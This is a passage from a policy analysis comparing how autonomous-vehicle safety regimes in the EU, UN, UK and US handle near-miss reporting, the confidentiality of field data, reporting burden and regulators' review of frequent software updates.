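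| US standing order and defect law | No | Serious crashes within five days; lesser ones monthly; defects within five working days | No | NHTSA; the public in part | Investigate, fine, order a recall |

### A near miss under each regime

Suppose the safety case for a driverless taxi assumes that its software detects pedestrians in dark clothing at 40 metres. One night, the software detects a man on a crossing at only 12 metres. The taxi brakes, but he has to jump back to the kerb. He is unhurt and the taxi is undamaged.

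Under UL 4600, the company should have an indicator for an assumption this important, such as the share of pedestrians detected too late. One late detection may be within the limit, but the company would still have to count it. Koopman and Wagner go further, arguing that uncertainty about a new technology obliges a company to monitor operation and respond to every incident, including near misses.

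Under ISO 21448, the engineers would investigate whether dark clothing, poor street lighting or something else triggered the late detection, and how often the taxis meet those conditions. SACE requires nothing at this point, but a verification plan written under it should show whether anyone tested detection of dark clothing at night.

The EU regulation's definition of a "non-critical occurrence" includes emergency manoeuvres to prevent a collision, but its list of events to report has no separate entry for near misses. A near miss clearly belongs on the list if the manufacturer regards it as a new safety-relevant scenario, and it then goes into the yearly report. If the manufacturer changes the system to correct a significant fault that poses an unreasonable risk, it has to report within a month. A manufacturer that corrects the fault may therefore have to report it sooner than one that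 does nothing, although general EU vehicle law requires manufacturers to report a serious risk immediately.

Under the UN regulation, the company's monitoring should find the event. Whether an authority would soon hear of it depends on the reporting thresholds and how countries apply them. In Britain, failing to give way to someone on a crossing may count as a traffic infraction even if nobody is injured. Provided somebody reports it, the infraction could lead to an investigation and sanctions under the new Act.

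The American order would not require the taxi company to report the near miss, because it defines a crash by a physical impact. NHTSA began to investigate Waymo's school-bus passings because of media reports, not crash reports. If the taxi company studied the near miss and concluded that its fleet had a safety defect, it would have to report that conclusion, so reporting depends largely on whether the company looks for a pattern.

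Much of this gap would close if companies also had to report any event that contradicts an assumption on which a claim about serious injury depends, whether or not the event caused harm. A short report could cover the assumption, what happened, how many similar demands the fleet has handled, and what the company will do next. Companies would need to have written their assumptions down, and a company with vague assumptions would have less to report than a careful one. The regulator would therefore have to check the list of assumptions at approval.

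### Confidentiality

Manufacturers worry that detailed reports could reveal their designs to competitors. In December 2025, the manufacturers' association OICA and the suppliers' association CLEPA proposed clarifying the confidentiality of in-service reports under the UN rules (GlobalAutoRegs, *WP.29 Regulatory Project*). OICA also proposed clarifying which simulation data companies must keep and what information they must give about their staff.

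Under the EU regulation, confidential analysis stays with the manufacturer, which must keep it for ten years after production ends. The approval authority can inspect it, for example at the company's engineering offices. In-service reports go to the authorities and the Commission, but the reporting rules don't require anyone to publish them. This protects designs, but outside researchers depend on what authorities and companies choose to release.

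In the United States, NHTSA publishes crash reports, but companies can claim confidentiality for the software version, the operational design domain and the written description of the crash. An outsider would need these details to connect a crash with a design-time assumption. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society raised a similar objection to the redactions in Exponent's report on Cruise.

Hawkins and colleagues point out that passengers and other road users bear the risk of an autonomous car, but engineers at the manufacturer decide whether that risk is acceptable. They therefore want the basis for that decision documented and communicated. Their guidance does not require companies to publish field data, but without some results from operation, the people who bear the risk can hardly judge whether the basis still holds.

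A regulator could publish useful results without raw data or source code. For the taxi, it could publish the assumed detection distance, the number of night-time encounters the company checked, the share in which detection fell short of that distance, and the date of the remedy. Competitors would learn something about the taxi's performance, but little about how its software works. Regulators would still need access to the recordings, because a summary can leave out the most important fact, as Cruise's written reports did in 2023 when they omitted the dragging.

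### Reporting burden and comparability

The US Department of Transportation said the 2025 amendment to its crash-reporting order was meant to remove unnecessary and duplicative reporting. Duplicate reports did slow a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, but removing them would not supply the missing mileage data.

Reviewing every near miss could overwhelm a regulator. Suppose a fleet the size of Waymo's drives 17 million miles a month and has one near miss every 5,000 miles. That makes 3,400 near misses a month, which would take about 570 hours to review at ten minutes each. A random sample of 100 would take about 17 hours. If one fault caused 3% of all near misses, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one near miss caused by that fault. The company should still separately report any assumptions that field data contradicts, because the sample would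 probably miss a rare but dangerous fault.

The EU asks for rates per hour or kilometre, which makes companies easier to compare, but each manufacturer compares its results with its own earlier assessment. Suppose company A predicted one failure to stop safely per million kilometres and records two, while company B predicted ten and records five. A has to explain an inconsistency and B does not, although B's vehicles fail more often. Regulators therefore need to compare each company's results with its own prediction, to test the safety case, and with other fleets in similar conditions, to test whether the prediction was demanding enough.

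International rules may reduce these differences but won't remove them. One delegate told the UN forum about national rules that are based on the global draft but add more detailed provisions, according to a session record from GlobalAutoRegs. The European Commission's October proposals include harmonising audits of safety management systems. That would make certificates easier to compare, although two companies with equally good processes can still define a near miss differently.

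### Reviewing frequent updates

A company that releases software every two weeks will issue 78 versions during a three-year EU certificate. If a regulator supervised 20 such companies and one engineer needed two weeks to review each release, the regulator would need 20 engineers for these reviews alone. Few regulators could recruit that many people with the right knowledge. Under the EU regulation, assessors are expected to know ISO 26262 and the predecessor of the current ISO 21448, and to understand how both relate to cybersecurity.

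The EU mainly assesses the manufacturer's processes and makes spot checks, which takes much less time than reviewing every release. The manufacturer must also report changes that affect the certificate. But a company with a good process can still release a bad update, and a regulator that looks only at processes may learn of the fault from a crash or a news report.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from the German project ExamAI, proposes attaching indicators to claims and assumptions, partly to make market surveillance more effective. A regulator could then concentrate on the updates that were followed by a change in an indicator. If late detections of pedestrians doubled after one of 78 updates, for example, an engineer could examine that update and spot-check the others. But the company chooses the indicators, so the regulator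 would have to review that choice and occasionally plant a fault to see whether the monitoring detects it.

The international motoring federation FIA welcomed the UN rules but regards them as the start of an evolving framework. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, it warned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the parent body of the working group that wrote the rules sought to extend the group's mandate by three years. Companies may therefore be running fleets under the regulation before the group has settled how in-service monitoring should work in practice.
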